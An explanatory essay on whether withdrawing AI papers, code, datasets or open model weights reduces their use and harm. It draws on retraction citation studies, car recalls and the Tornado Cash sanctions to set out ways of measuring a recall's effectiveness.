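# Can dangerous AI papers, code or model weights be effectively recalled?

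## What it means to recall a paper, code or model weights

In August 2025 Microsoft published the code of VibeVoice-TTS, a program that turns a script into as much as 90 minutes of speech in up to four voices. It removed the code eleven days later, on 5 September. According to the news log of Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent".

Developers, journals and hosting platforms sometimes withdraw AI research in this way after publication. The question is whether doing so reduces use of the material, especially dangerous use, when other people may already have copies. For trained AI models, the usual answer is an unqualified no, which may be right but combines several claims that need separate evidence.

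### What there is to recall

AI research reaches the public as papers, code, datasets and model weights, and a person needs different things to use each. A paper describes a method and its results. To use the method, a reader has to understand it, write the program, gather the data and pay for the computing. With the code, the reader can skip most of the programming but still needs either training data or a model that is already trained. A dataset is a collection of examples, such as photographs of faces, for training or testing models. Its user still needs the training code and computing power.

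Model weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how an AI model behaves. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) singles them out among a model's components because they result from a very resource-intensive training process. Anyone who downloads the weights avoids that expense and needs little else to run the model. For gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025, the company directs users to the weights, common open programs for running them, and graphics processors they can own or rent. Users can also fine-tune the models, which means training them further on new examples to change how they behave.

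An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. A hosted model stays on its operator's servers, and users send it requests and receive answers.

These differences affect what a recall could achieve. Someone who has read a dangerous paper may still lack the skill or money to act on it, and removing the accompanying code keeps that obstacle in place for people who have not yet copied the code. Someone who has a capable model's weights needs much less additional skill or money, and nothing more from the developer.

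People also make derivatives of what they download, such as fine-tuned models, cropped datasets and rewritten programs, which keep part of the original. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan count models trained on a dataset as derivatives, as well as altered copies of it. One of their examples is a set of images for recognising the same person in different pictures, which its makers cropped from DukeMTMC, a dataset for tracking people across several cameras. As far as Peng and colleagues could determine, a computer could do all the cropping automatically, at far lower cost than filming and labelling people again.

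Model weights can be reused in a wider range of ways. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what another party can do with a downloaded model: fine-tune it for a different purpose, combine it with other models, remove its safety mechanisms, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, build it into an agent that operates other software, and pass on the result. None of this requires the developer's cooperation or knowledge. A recall aimed only at the original file misses all the models and agents made from it.

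### Retraction, withdrawal, takedown and recall

A retraction is a journal's formal statement that readers should no longer rely on a published paper. The journal publishes a retraction notice, which doesn't always give the reason, and the paper usually stays readable. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which issues guidelines to journals, defines retraction as a way to correct the literature and alert readers to articles so flawed "that their findings and conclusions cannot be relied upon" (quoted in the publisher MDPI's *Amending the Scientific Record*). Danger isn't part of this definition, and a paper on how to strip the safeguards from a model could be dangerous precisely because its findings are reliable.

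Withdrawal means that the publisher or developer stops offering the material at its original address, as Microsoft did with its speech code. The datasets that Peng and colleagues call "retracted" were withdrawn in this sense, because their creators removed them from their official pages, whereas a retracted paper normally stays up. In a takedown, the hosting platform removes the material, either by its own decision or at someone's request. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face, the central site for sharing open-weight models, removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but left up many others whose safety filters had been stripped out.

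A recall is any attempt, after release, to stop further use of a paper, code, dataset or model, including copies already handed out. A journal, developer or platform can complete a retraction, withdrawal or takedown in an afternoon, but these acts may serve the aim of stopping further use well or badly. In its notice, Microsoft explained why the code was no longer in the repository, but did not ask people who already had it to delete it or stop using it.

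Recalling a hosted model can nearly achieve its aim. The operator can watch for abuse, cut off a user, change the safeguards or shut the model down, and no working copy survives elsewhere unless someone has stolen the weights. The hard cases all involve material that is already outside its owner's control.

### Why a file is harder to recall than a car

The word "recall" suggests a faulty car, and the comparison is useful mainly for showing how recalling a paper, code or model weights differs. When a manufacturer in the United States finds a safety defect, the U.S. Code's *Notification procedures* require it to notify each registered owner whose name and address it can reasonably find through state records or other sources. When an owner brings the car in, the manufacturer must repair it free of charge, replace it or refund the price less depreciation. This is possible because there is a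 list of owners and each has a car to hand over, and every repair leaves one fewer dangerous car on the road.

Even with both advantages, car recalls fall well short of completion. *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, reports that an average of 65.8 percent of affected vehicles were repaired in recalls begun between 2012 and 2022. The rate is around 87 percent for cars up to three years old, because they still go back to the dealer for servicing. Older cars change hands, so recall letters go to the wrong address. In the recall of Takata airbags, the largest in the country's history, up to 30 percent of vehicles were unreachable for reasons such as export, theft and scrapping. NHTSA also cannot force owners to bring their cars in for repair.

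There is no list of who owns copies of an openly released file. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a developer that has released weights can no longer observe who runs the model, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. Nor can it rely on labelling mechanisms built into the weights, since users can remove or circumvent them. Restricting access can partly remedy the lack of a list. Peng and colleagues suggest that creators of riskier datasets decide on each access request individually, and creators who did so would at least know whom they had approved.

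The second deficiency cannot be remedied that way. Someone who returns a copy of a file may have kept another, and a single remaining copy can supply any number of new users. So while a car recall that reaches two thirds of the vehicles removes a large part of the danger, a file recall that reached two thirds of the copies might remove very little, depending on how easily new users could find the rest.

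A recall also depends partly on what the holder wants. A faulty airbag may injure the driver, so the driver benefits from a free repair. But someone who uses a speech program to clone voices for fraud wants the feature that worried the developer, and the developer has nothing to offer in exchange for giving it up.

### Two ways a recall could work

Writing about datasets that their creators had removed after ethical criticism, Peng and colleagues describe two ways removal might reduce harm. It can make the data unavailable, which puts a hard limit on use, or it can exert a "normative influence" by signalling to the community that people should no longer use the data. Both apply equally well to papers, code and weights.

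The first depends on what copies exist. It works to the extent that people got the material from its original address, and it weakens with every mirror (a copy kept at another address) and every derivative that contains enough of the original to replace it. It does not depend on anyone's good will, because people who cannot find the file cannot use it, even if they intend to misuse it.

The second route can work even when copies are widespread, because it acts on people's willingness to use them. Other institutions can also act on the creators' message. For example, once the creators have clearly said that a dataset should not be used, a conference can require authors to check that they have not used it. But the message has to be clear, and it has to reach people who care about it. Neither route worked well for the two withdrawn datasets that Peng and colleagues studied, which researchers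 went on using in papers the following year. Peng and colleagues attribute this partly to the creators never clearly telling anyone to stop.

Clearer notices would help with researchers who have reputations to protect and reviewers to satisfy, but would do little about fraudsters. Peng and colleagues say explicitly that their recommendations assume willing creators, conference committees and researchers, and they leave "callous or malicious users" out of scope. That is sensible for a study of research ethics, but it excludes the people who matter most when the worry is a cyberattack. Against them, a recall has to rely almost wholly on the first route, which copying undermines. They could even learn from a public warning which file to look for.

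### The claim that release is irreversible

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the usual argument against recall clearly in late July 2026: "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". He gave this as one reason open-weight models may carry more risk than closed ones. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had come close to the best American systems at a fraction of their cost, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was weighing action against such models. Amodei argued that because weights cannot be withdrawn, testing should be mandatory for all sufficiently capable models before release. He did not ask for a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

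The companies on the other side of the dispute had already agreed that a developer cannot get released weights back. Their open letter of 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urged policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. Willison counted 235 signatory companies in *Open letters about AI development*. Microsoft, which had withdrawn its own speech code less than a year before, led the effort. The signatories accepted that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argued that this does not justify prohibition, because defenders against AI-assisted attacks need models comparable to the attackers'. Amodei doubted that broad access necessarily favours defenders, and pointed to biology, where an attack might be quick to prepare and a defence might take years.

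OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* warned that determined attackers could retrain the released models for harm and that the company would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) uses the larger of those models, which has more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, as its example of an irreversible release. Downloads can exceed users, since one person or automated system may fetch a file many times, but no developer is going to track down that many copies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the inability to rescind access among five properties that distinguish open-weight models.

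Taken literally, Amodei's sentence is too strong. A developer can always withdraw weights by deleting the download page, and if nobody had yet taken a copy, the recall would be complete. But people mean that withdrawal does not erase the copies already made. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, states this more carefully, saying that there is no way to carry out a "wholesale rollback of all existing copies". For any model that many people have downloaded, this is almost certain, because it follows from how files work.

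But that claim is about whether copies exist, and it does not settle how much people use them. Withdrawal might leave thousands of copies in place and still reduce use, because newcomers no longer come across the material, companies avoid a product that its maker has disowned, or researchers choose something with a maintained page and a valid licence. Conversely, even if a developer could erase every copy of a model, people might carry on doing what they did before with an equally good substitute that was easily available.

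Dangerous use must also be considered separately, because the people responsible for it may be the last to be deterred. The same report notes that motivated actors can still obtain a withdrawn model if someone has rehosted it or kept a local copy. A recall could therefore cut total use sharply by discouraging casual and law-abiding users, yet prevent almost none of the harm. It could also prevent most of the harm while barely reducing total use, if most of the harm came from opportunists who would not search for long.

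## How to tell whether a recall has reduced use

A recall has reduced use if people use the material less than they would have done without the recall. That second quantity is the counterfactual use. It never actually occurs, so nobody can count it and someone has to estimate it. Given an estimate, the effectiveness of a recall, E, is simple to write down:

E = 1 − (use after the recall ÷ use expected without it)

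If a model would have had 1,000 users next month but has 400 after its withdrawal, E is 0.6, meaning the recall prevented 60 percent of the use. E is 1 if all use stopped and 0 if the recall made no difference. It can also be negative, if publicity about the withdrawal attracts more people than the withdrawal turns away. The same formula can measure harm instead of use, and the two results can differ widely.

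### Use fades without a recall

Comparing use before and after a recall can badly overstate the recall's effect, because interest in most AI models collapses on its own. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, collected the public comments and proposed edits attached to 1.1 million models on Hugging Face between May 2022 and December 2024. They found that 8.5 percent of the models had any comments or proposed edits. Among models with at least 100 days of activity, the numbers of comments and commenters spiked at the start, fell steeply, and levelled off at a low level after about 50 days. Activity on a model's page lasted 43 days on average.

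People were still interested in AI, as total comments on the site rose more than eightfold over the period, but they had moved on to newer releases. Among people who run models on Apple's chips, Choksi and colleagues saw most of the discussion move from each release to the next. So a developer who withdrew a typical model on its twentieth day and checked again on its seventieth would find a steep fall in discussion, but would probably have found much the same fall without withdrawing it.

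Comments are a weak proxy for use, because many come from people who cannot get a model to run and who presumably stop commenting once it works. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) measures use more directly by counting the scientific papers that used each of 62 language models in their methods. These counts also rise, peak and decline, but over years. Models released in 2019 peaked after about four years, those from 2022 after two, and those from 2023 after a year and a half.

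A before-and-after count can understate or overstate a recall's effect. If a developer withdraws a model while scientists are still taking it up, use might have doubled without the withdrawal, and a flat count would hide a large effect. Withdrawals may also tend to follow a burst of attention, because developers learn of misuse that way. Such bursts usually subside anyway, so a fall in use after a withdrawal may not be due to it. A before-and-after count also needs a baseline, and Microsoft removed its VibeVoice speech code after eleven days, which is hardly enough time to establish one.

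### Finding a comparison

One way to estimate how much use there would have been without the recall is to extend the earlier trend. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) applies a formula for the citation of scientific papers to the number of fine-tuned models that people make from an original. The shape of the curve depends on how soon adoption peaks, how quickly it decays, and how attractive the model is relative to others. A researcher could fit such a curve to the period before a withdrawal and project it forward, provided that the period is long enough to fit the curve.

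The more common way is to compare recalled items with matched controls, which are similar items that nobody recalled. Most of the better citation studies of retraction do this. In *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, Memon, West and O'Connor (2025) matched each of 5,256 retracted papers with papers from the same year, discipline, and journal or conference that had exactly the same number of citations up to the year of the retraction. Half of the retracted papers had 27 or more matches. The matches' citations over the next five years provide an estimate of how many the retracted paper would have received if it had not been retracted. Dividing the retracted paper's actual citations over those years by that estimate gives 1 − E.

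Where exact matches are unavailable, researchers can compare changes instead of levels. This is the difference-in-differences method:

effect = (after − before, for the recalled item) − (after − before, for the controls)

Suppose, with invented figures, that monthly downloads of a withdrawn model fall from 1,000 to 300, while those of a similar model that stayed up fall from 1,000 to 600. The withdrawn model's downloads fell by 70 percent, but the other model lost 400 downloads without a recall. The estimated effect of the recall is therefore −700 − (−400) = −300, or 300 fewer downloads a month. Dividing that reduction by the 600 downloads expected without a recall gives an E of 0.5.

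The method assumes that without the recall, downloads of both models would have followed parallel paths, which can mean changing by the same number or by the same proportion. If the comparison model had started at 2,000 downloads and fallen to 1,200, it would still have kept 60 percent of them but lost 800. Comparing the absolute losses would then suggest that the withdrawal had raised downloads by 100, while comparing proportions would still give an E of 0.5. This is one reason to match on earlier popularity, as Memon and colleagues did. Ratios are safer for things that fade in proportion to their size, but they become erratic when the comparison model's count is close to zero.

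Matching cannot remove every difference. Memon and colleagues point out that retracted papers are more likely than their matches to contain fraud or error, and readers might have gradually stopped using a bad paper even without a retraction. Models present a similar problem. Developers withdraw the ones that people misuse, and those may be unusually good at something, so people might otherwise have kept using them for longer than the comparison models.

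A withdrawal can also change how much the controls are used. If 100 of the people who lost the withdrawn model switch to the comparison model, its downloads end at 700 instead of 600, and E appears to be 57 percent instead of 50. One remedy is to choose controls that the intervention cannot affect. *Catch Me If You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) compares the browsing of 20,000 people in Germany and three control countries when kino.to, a video piracy site that served the German market, shut down unexpectedly. This is harder to do for an AI model because a withdrawal from the internet usually applies everywhere at once.

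### Availability, downloads, use and harm

Even a perfect comparison provides information only about what it measures. People who discuss recall often use four different measures interchangeably.

Availability is whether someone who wants the material can get it, from the original address or anywhere else. Downloads and citations show that people have fetched the material or referred to it. Actual use means running the model, training on the dataset or applying the method. Harm is the damage that this use does to other people.

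Researchers mostly count downloads and citations, because these are the traces of use they can count. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion downloads of open-weight models, counting at most one per user per day. Old models drew a disproportionate share, largely because outdated software keeps downloading them automatically without anyone using them. Downloads can also understate use, since someone can download a file once and run it for years. A later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* therefore treats downloads as a proxy for attention and reuse, not as a direct measure of deployment. Citations are also a poor sign that someone ran a model. Of the 108,514 papers citing the models that Trišović followed, an automated classifier identified 22,504, about a fifth, as having used the model. The classifier missed many genuine uses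 in a hand-checked sample, so the true share may be higher.

Downloads can stay high even when a model is no longer officially available. In August 2024 the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator, from its official page, as ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported. Yet in the data that Longpre and colleagues compiled, two copies were among the ten most downloaded of all models created over the following year, with 2.4 and 1.1 percent of total downloads. Some of those downloads may be automatic. To filter out automatic downloads, the analysis ignores downloads of models more than a year old, but it still counts those of a new copy of an old model because the copy has a new creation date.

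In one case from outside AI, the reverse happened, and use collapsed while the tool stayed available. Tornado Cash is a program that runs on public blockchains and pools people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot trace who paid whom. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned it for laundering stolen funds, which made it illegal for Americans to use. Nobody could delete the program, and it kept running. Because the blockchains record every deposit and withdrawal, researchers can observe its use directly. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) reports that transactions fell by more than 90 percent within a month on all three blockchains it examined, and stayed low even after the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

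Cristodaro and colleagues go too far in concluding that legal and reputational signals alone can disable a tool like Tornado Cash. Within days of the sanctions, infrastructure providers had blocked access and Dutch authorities had arrested a developer (Wu and Bear, 2026, *Crypto privacy after sanctions*), so using the program had become less convenient as well as less respectable. Tornado Cash also hides each user among the others, so it protects people less well as others leave. Model weights work equally well however many people use them, so a similar stigma would probably reduce their use by less.

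Whether the sanctions appear to have worked also depends on the measure used. Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found a lasting fall in transactions and in the diversity of users, but they also found that net flows of money into most of the program's pools returned to or exceeded earlier levels, though Cristodaro and colleagues report continued outflows. By August 2024 the dollar value held in the program had returned to its level at the start of the sanctions, but Axios' *Sanctions have slowed Tornado Cash, but usage is rising* (2024) attributed that largely to higher cryptocurrency prices.

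Harm from Tornado Cash did not fall in line with its use. Wu and Bear report that daily transactions on the main version of the program fell 97 percent, but they cite research finding that attackers still used it in 78 percent of security incidents on the Ethereum blockchain up to mid-2025. They think legitimate users left while criminals adapted. Other privacy services would be poor controls for checking this, because Wu and Bear think the sanctions frightened people away from the whole sector, and because one competitor, Railgun, grew from 13 percent of the market in 2022 to 71 percent in 2025.

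### A small model of harm

This calculation shows how much a recall's effects on use and harm can differ. It sorts people who do not yet have a copy of the material into groups by how hard they will try to get one. For each group i, w_i is its share of the harm expected without a recall, and d_i is the fraction by which the recall cuts its use. The easier mirrors make it to find another copy, the smaller d_i becomes. Harm from new users falls by the fraction equal to the sum of w_i × d_i over all groups.

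Two corrections follow. Some of the eventual users already hold a copy when the recall begins, and the model assumes that it does not affect them. If their share is f, the fall in harm has to be multiplied by (1 − f). And some of the people who give up on the recalled material will do the same thing with a substitute. If their share is s, a further factor of (1 − s) applies:

fall in harm = (1 − f) × (1 − s) × sum of (w_i × d_i)

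The figures below are made up for illustration. In this example, casual users are numerous, fairly harmless and easy to deter, while determined users are few, dangerous and hard to deter. Everyone uses the material equally often.

| Group | Share of users | Share of harm | Cut in use | Contribution to fall in use | Contribution to fall in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 95% | 20% | 60% | 57 points | 12 points |
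| Determined | 5% | 80% | 10% | 0.5 points | 8 points |
| Both | 100% | 100% | | 57.5% | 20% |

Among new users, use falls by 57.5 percent and harm by 20 percent. If a quarter of eventual users already have a copy (f = 0.25) and half of those deterred find a substitute (s = 0.5), harm falls by only 0.75 × 0.5 × 20, or 7.5 percent. Use of the recalled material still falls by 43 percent, because that figure doesn't count the use of substitutes. A developer who tracked only use would therefore conclude that the recall had worked fairly well.

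Using a single f for everyone assumes that determined users are no quicker to get a copy than casual ones, which is doubtful. If 80 percent of the determined users and 22 percent of the casual ones already had copies, the overall share would still be about a quarter, but harm would fall by only 5.5 percent. Using fixed values also ignores time. f grows every day that the material stays up, and d_i may shrink as new mirrors appear, so a recall that looks effective after a month could look useless after a year.

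The model also makes harm proportional to use. That may be roughly right for fraud with cloned voices, where half as many fraudsters should mean about half as many victims. It is a poor assumption for an attack that needs to succeed only once, because one remaining user with the right skills could cause most of the harm the recall was meant to prevent.

The factor (1 − s) assumes that a substitute is exactly as harmful as the original, but it could be more harmful. In August 2010 a new formulation of the painkiller OxyContin made the tablets harder to inject or snort. *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments* attributes a reduction in overdoses from prescribed opioids to this change and tighter prescribing, but warns that these measures may have pushed people towards heroin and fentanyl. *Opioids and Chronic Pain* notes that heroin deaths rose most in the states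 where OxyContin misuse had been most common. Similarly, if people who lose access to a model with some safeguards turn to one with none, a recall could increase harm even while use of the recalled model falls sharply.

The closest thing to a measured d_i for separate groups again comes from Tornado Cash. *Tornado Cash Volume Dramatically Reduced Post Sanctions*, by TRM Labs, which sells blockchain-tracing services, compares February to July 2022 with the same months of 2023. Total volume fell by about 85 percent and illicit volume by about 77 percent. (TRM also says that the illicit share nearly doubled, but these two figures imply a rise of only about half.) If roughly 30 percent of the earlier volume was illicit, as an estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis suggests, lawful volume must have fallen by about 88 percent. Criminals were therefore somewhat harder to deter than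 lawful users, but by a much smaller margin than in the table. These figures compare dollar volumes before and after the sanctions, with no control group. They are also hard to reconcile with attackers' continued use of the program in most incidents, unless the biggest launderers left and many smaller ones stayed.

TRM Labs reports that North Korean hackers, who were among Tornado Cash's biggest users and had put about a billion dollars through it, largely switched to other mixing services. Because of this substitution, the 77 percent fall in illicit volume overstates the fall in laundering by an unknown amount. In a better-controlled study, Aguiar and colleagues found that the shutdown of kino.to did little to reduce piracy, mainly because viewers quickly switched to other unlicensed sites, which implies a high s. Users of a model that was well ahead of its rivals would not have such close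 substitutes, at least until the rivals caught up.

Most of these terms are unknown for AI models. A developer could roughly estimate f from its download logs, but the logs would miss copies that people had passed on, and the developer would also have to forecast how many users were still to come. Nobody appears to have measured w_i for any AI model, and the estimated reduction in harm depends heavily on it. If the casual users in the example caused 80 percent of the harm instead of 20, the same recall would cut harm by about 19 percent instead of 7.5.

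## What retraction does to the citation of papers

Researchers have often estimated how much retraction, a form of recall, reduces the use of scientific papers, as measured by citations. Retracted papers normally stay online, so any effect must come from the journal's notice rather than from reduced access. The large controlled studies suggest that a retracted paper loses around 60 percent of the citations it would otherwise have received. Most authors who still cite it give no sign of knowing about the retraction.

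### How many citations disappear

*Governing knowledge in the scientific community* (Furman, Jensen and Murray, 2012) compared biomedical papers retracted between 1972 and 2006 with matched controls. According to The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, there were 677 retractions, and the controls were the papers published just before and after each retracted one. Annual citations of the retracted papers fell by 65 percent relative to the controls. The fall was 50 percent in the first year and 72 percent by the tenth, so E, the proportion of use prevented, rose from 0.5 to 0.72.

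Publishing delays probably explain part of the slow start. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022) cites a median of 224 days between submission and publication at medical journals. Many authors who published in the months after a retraction had therefore finished writing before it.

More recent figures are very close to these. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026) compared 11,788 papers retracted between 2000 and 2021 with controls from the same journals and years. In each of the five years before retraction, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the controls. They received 0.66 times as many in the first year after retraction and 0.47 times as many in the second. If they would otherwise have kept their lead, retraction reduced their citations by 49 percent in the first year and 64 percent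 in the second. The effect is smaller if the lead would have shrunk anyway.

Some studies have found no fall in citations after retraction. In 2010 Neale, Dailey and Abrams reported that papers affected by scientific misconduct received about as many citations after retraction as a control group did. When a reader of The Scholarly Kitchen asked about the contradiction, one of Furman's team replied that Neale's group had compared total citations after retraction, whereas Furman's had compared changes in each paper's citation rate. Papers that are later retracted tend to start with more citations than their neighbours, so they can lose a large share and still be cited about as often. That may not be the whole explanation, since the retracted papers in Mohasel Arjomandi's study fell well below their controls even without adjustment for the earlier lead.

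Studd, Grey, Bolland and Avenell found in a 2026 study that retractions and other notices had little or no detectable effect on citations, as Retraction Watch reported in *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds*. They followed the citations of 172 papers on clinical trials by a single nutrition researcher. Journals had retracted 23 of the papers, published expressions of concern (public warnings that stop short of retraction) about 38, put some other notice on 41, and left 70 unmarked. Citations of both marked and unmarked papers peaked 45 to 65 months after publication and then declined at similar rates.

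This study covers only 23 retractions, all of one person's work, so it cannot overturn results from thousands of papers. Jodi Schneider, who studies retraction at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, doubted that it could be generalised, while Studd and colleagues thought it could because the trials had appeared in 65 journals. Timing may explain much of the difference in results. The retraction notices in this study came on average five years after publication, when citations were peaking anyway, whereas half the retractions in Furman's sample came within two years. Studd and colleagues told Retraction Watch that after five years the trials were probably embedded in the literature and in databases. An average fall of 60 percent may therefore include late retractions that barely reduce citations.

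### Well-known papers and the network model

Memon and colleagues used their 5,256 retracted papers and 651,829 controls to test whether retraction reduces citations more for well-known papers. They grouped the papers by citations before retraction (none, 1 to 8, 9 to 30, and more than 30) and compared later citations with those of the controls, both as a difference and as a ratio. The difference tends to exaggerate the effect on well-known papers because they have more citations to lose. The ratio tends to understate it, since a paper with one expected citation loses 100 percent by losing that one, while a paper with 100 expected citations can lose 99 of them and has lost only 99 percent.

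Papers that were cited more before retraction lost more citations, both in number and as a proportion, although papers with no citations before retraction did not fit the pattern for proportion. For the number lost, every comparison between groups was statistically significant. The evidence for proportion is weaker: papers with more than 30 citations lost a clearly larger proportion than those with 1 to 8, but the middle group was not distinguishable from either.

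The prediction came from a model that LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor published in 2021, which treats a false finding like an infectious disease. Each person in a network is in one of three states. Neutral people have never heard the finding, misinformed people believe it, and corrected people know about the retraction. In each round, the model randomly pairs people with someone they are connected to. A neutral person can pick up the false belief from a misinformed one, and a misinformed person can learn of the retraction from a corrected one. People can move only in that order:

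neutral → misinformed → corrected

LaCroix and colleagues argue that nobody learns of a retraction before learning of the finding, because people pass on what is relevant to the listener, and a retraction is hardly relevant to someone who has never heard of the finding. People also stop sharing a belief some time after learning it, so some people hear the finding but never meet anyone who is still talking about the retraction, and they stay misinformed permanently.

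A later retraction can leave fewer people misinformed in the end. Suppose a journal retracts a finding when 5 people out of 100 believe it. Almost everyone a corrected person meets is neutral about the finding and has no use for the correction, so it spreads slowly. The corrected people may stop sharing the correction while the finding is still reaching new believers. If the journal waits until 80 people believe the finding, most people are ready to hear the correction and pass it on.

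The result does not justify delaying retractions, because it covers only what people eventually believe, not what they do with the false belief in the meantime. Memon and colleagues warn against applying the model directly to real scientific communities, where scientists also doubt new results and hear objections to them. They tested only the related prediction that widely known findings are easier to retract. The trials that Studd and colleagues followed suggest that delay does not help in practice, perhaps because researchers find papers through databases and reviews as well as through colleagues.

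News of a retraction does seem to spread more when the paper is well known, so journals need to publicize retractions of obscure papers more actively. Memon and colleagues also suggest that the notice explain how the paper could mislead later research, so that more readers would see why the retraction matters to them.

### Effects on neighbouring papers

A retraction can also reduce citations of other papers on related topics. In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) identified about 60,000 articles closely related in topic to 1,104 retracted biomedical papers and compared them with 110,000 articles from the same journals and periods. The related articles lost 5 to 10 percent of their citations, 6 percent on average. This decline was lasting and about a tenth as large as that of the retracted papers. Fewer new papers appeared in the affected fields, and funding from the US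 National Institutes of Health declined even more sharply.

Azoulay and colleagues classified each retraction by whether later researchers could still build on the work. Related papers were cited less if fraud or error had invalidated the retracted paper's results or put them in doubt. Retractions that left the findings sound, as when a publisher had printed an article twice by mistake, had no broad effect on the field. Citations of related papers fell more after fraud than after honest error, even when the retracted results were equally useless.

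That last comparison suggests that scientists were protecting their reputations as well as correcting their beliefs. Researchers in industry, who have less to gain from academic standing, responded much less to retractions than academics did. Azoulay and colleagues take this as evidence that academics overreact and abandon some good work.

### How the remaining citations read

Hsiao and Schneider found that retraction did not change how authors cited the retracted papers. They started from 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, and found 48,134 sentences or table cells citing them in open-access articles. Of these, 13,252 came from articles published after the calendar year of the retraction, and only 722 of those, or 5.4 percent, acknowledged it.

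Earlier studies mostly found similar rates. One from 1990 found that 5 of 178 citations, about 3 percent, acknowledged the retraction. Citations of notorious papers acknowledge the retraction more often. In 2004 *The Lancet* partly retracted Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism, and in 2010 it retracted the paper fully. Among the paper's citations, 38 percent of those from 2005 to 2010 acknowledged a retraction, as did 72 percent of those from 2011 to 2018. For two retracted papers about Covid-19, the share was 47.5 percent. Some authors cite such papers as examples of bad science, so a high citation count after retraction does not always mean that people still believe them.

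Citations of a paper can fall sharply after its retraction even if very few of the remaining citations acknowledge it. Suppose that a paper would have received 100 more citations if its journal had not retracted it. A fall of about 60 percent leaves 40, and if 5.4 percent of those acknowledge the retraction, about 2 do and 38 do not. This example combines figures from separate samples. Furman and colleagues counted citations of papers retracted by 2006, while Hsiao and Schneider counted passages from a different collection of articles, and one article can contain several passages about the same retracted paper.

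Citations that do not acknowledge the retraction have nevertheless fallen from 100 to 38. A researcher who learns of a retraction will usually leave the paper out, and so will not appear in any sample of people who cite it. The sample consists mainly of people who did not know about the retraction, along with some who knew and ignored it, so the figure of 5.4 percent does not mean that 95 percent of researchers ignore retractions.

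Not all of the 38 would make serious use of the paper. In a content analysis that Budd, Coble and Anderson presented in 2011, 78 percent of citations mentioned the retracted paper only in a literature review or other background. Another 16 percent discussed it more substantively, sometimes as a basis for the new work. Individual cases can be much worse. Schneider studied the citations of a retracted respiratory medicine paper, and more than 41 percent of those that omitted the retraction described the paper in detail, according to Lab Manager's *Retracted research papers*.

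### Computer science and AI papers

The evidence for computer science is thinner. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* (Shepperd and Yousefi, 2023) examined 120 of the 2,816 retracted computer science papers in the Retraction Watch database: 25 reviews and a random sample of 95 others. Of the 120, 76 (63 percent) were cited in the year after their retraction or later. There were 672 such citations in all. The median paper had two and the most cited had 82.

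In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) found that 212 of 397 retracted papers from all disciplines, or 53 percent, had at least one citation a year or more after retraction. One paper accounted for 637 of the 2,210 citations. Computer science looks slightly worse by comparison, although Gracia drew the sample differently from Shepperd and Yousefi, and the papers in the two samples had been retracted for different lengths of time.

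Neither percentage shows how much retraction reduced citation. A paper that went from 50 citations a year to one would still count as cited, and retraction would seem to have worked on a paper that nobody would have cited anyway. Many retracted computer science papers had little content to cite, since journals had retracted 14 percent of them as randomly generated text. Sixteen nonsense papers in Shepperd and Yousefi's sample had nine citations in total, but one retracted review of obstacle-avoidance algorithms, whose notice listed nonsensical content among the reasons, had seven, none of them self-citations.

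*Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* (Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan, 2026) reviewed 335 retracted journal articles on AI. It reports that 51.1 percent had a field citation ratio above 1, meaning more citations than similar publications in the same field, and interprets this as continued influence after retraction. The figure does not support that interpretation because the paper's definition of the ratio, unlike its description of a separate citation count, is not limited to citations after retraction. Half of the articles had been in circulation for at least 550 days before they were retracted, which is plenty of time to collect citations.

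The citation counts may also include citations from before retraction. Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan found that articles with a longer gap between publication and retraction had more citations. This suggests that the counts include the earlier period, because a later retraction leaves less time to collect citations afterwards. The review shows that many retracted AI articles had attracted above-average attention at some point, but not how retraction affected that attention.

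It also excludes conference papers, which made up about 70 percent of the retracted computer science papers in Shepperd and Yousefi's data. So there is still no good estimate of E for AI papers, and the biomedical figure of around 0.6 is the nearest available.

### What withdrawal from arXiv leaves readable

Many AI papers first appear on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review or without it. According to the site's help page, *Withdrawing an article*, nobody can completely remove a paper once arXiv has announced it. A withdrawal adds a new version, which becomes the default page, gives the reason and offers no download. Earlier versions stay in the submission history, with their full text and a banner announcing the withdrawal. arXiv calls this withdrawal, but it works more like a retraction because the material remains available at its original address.

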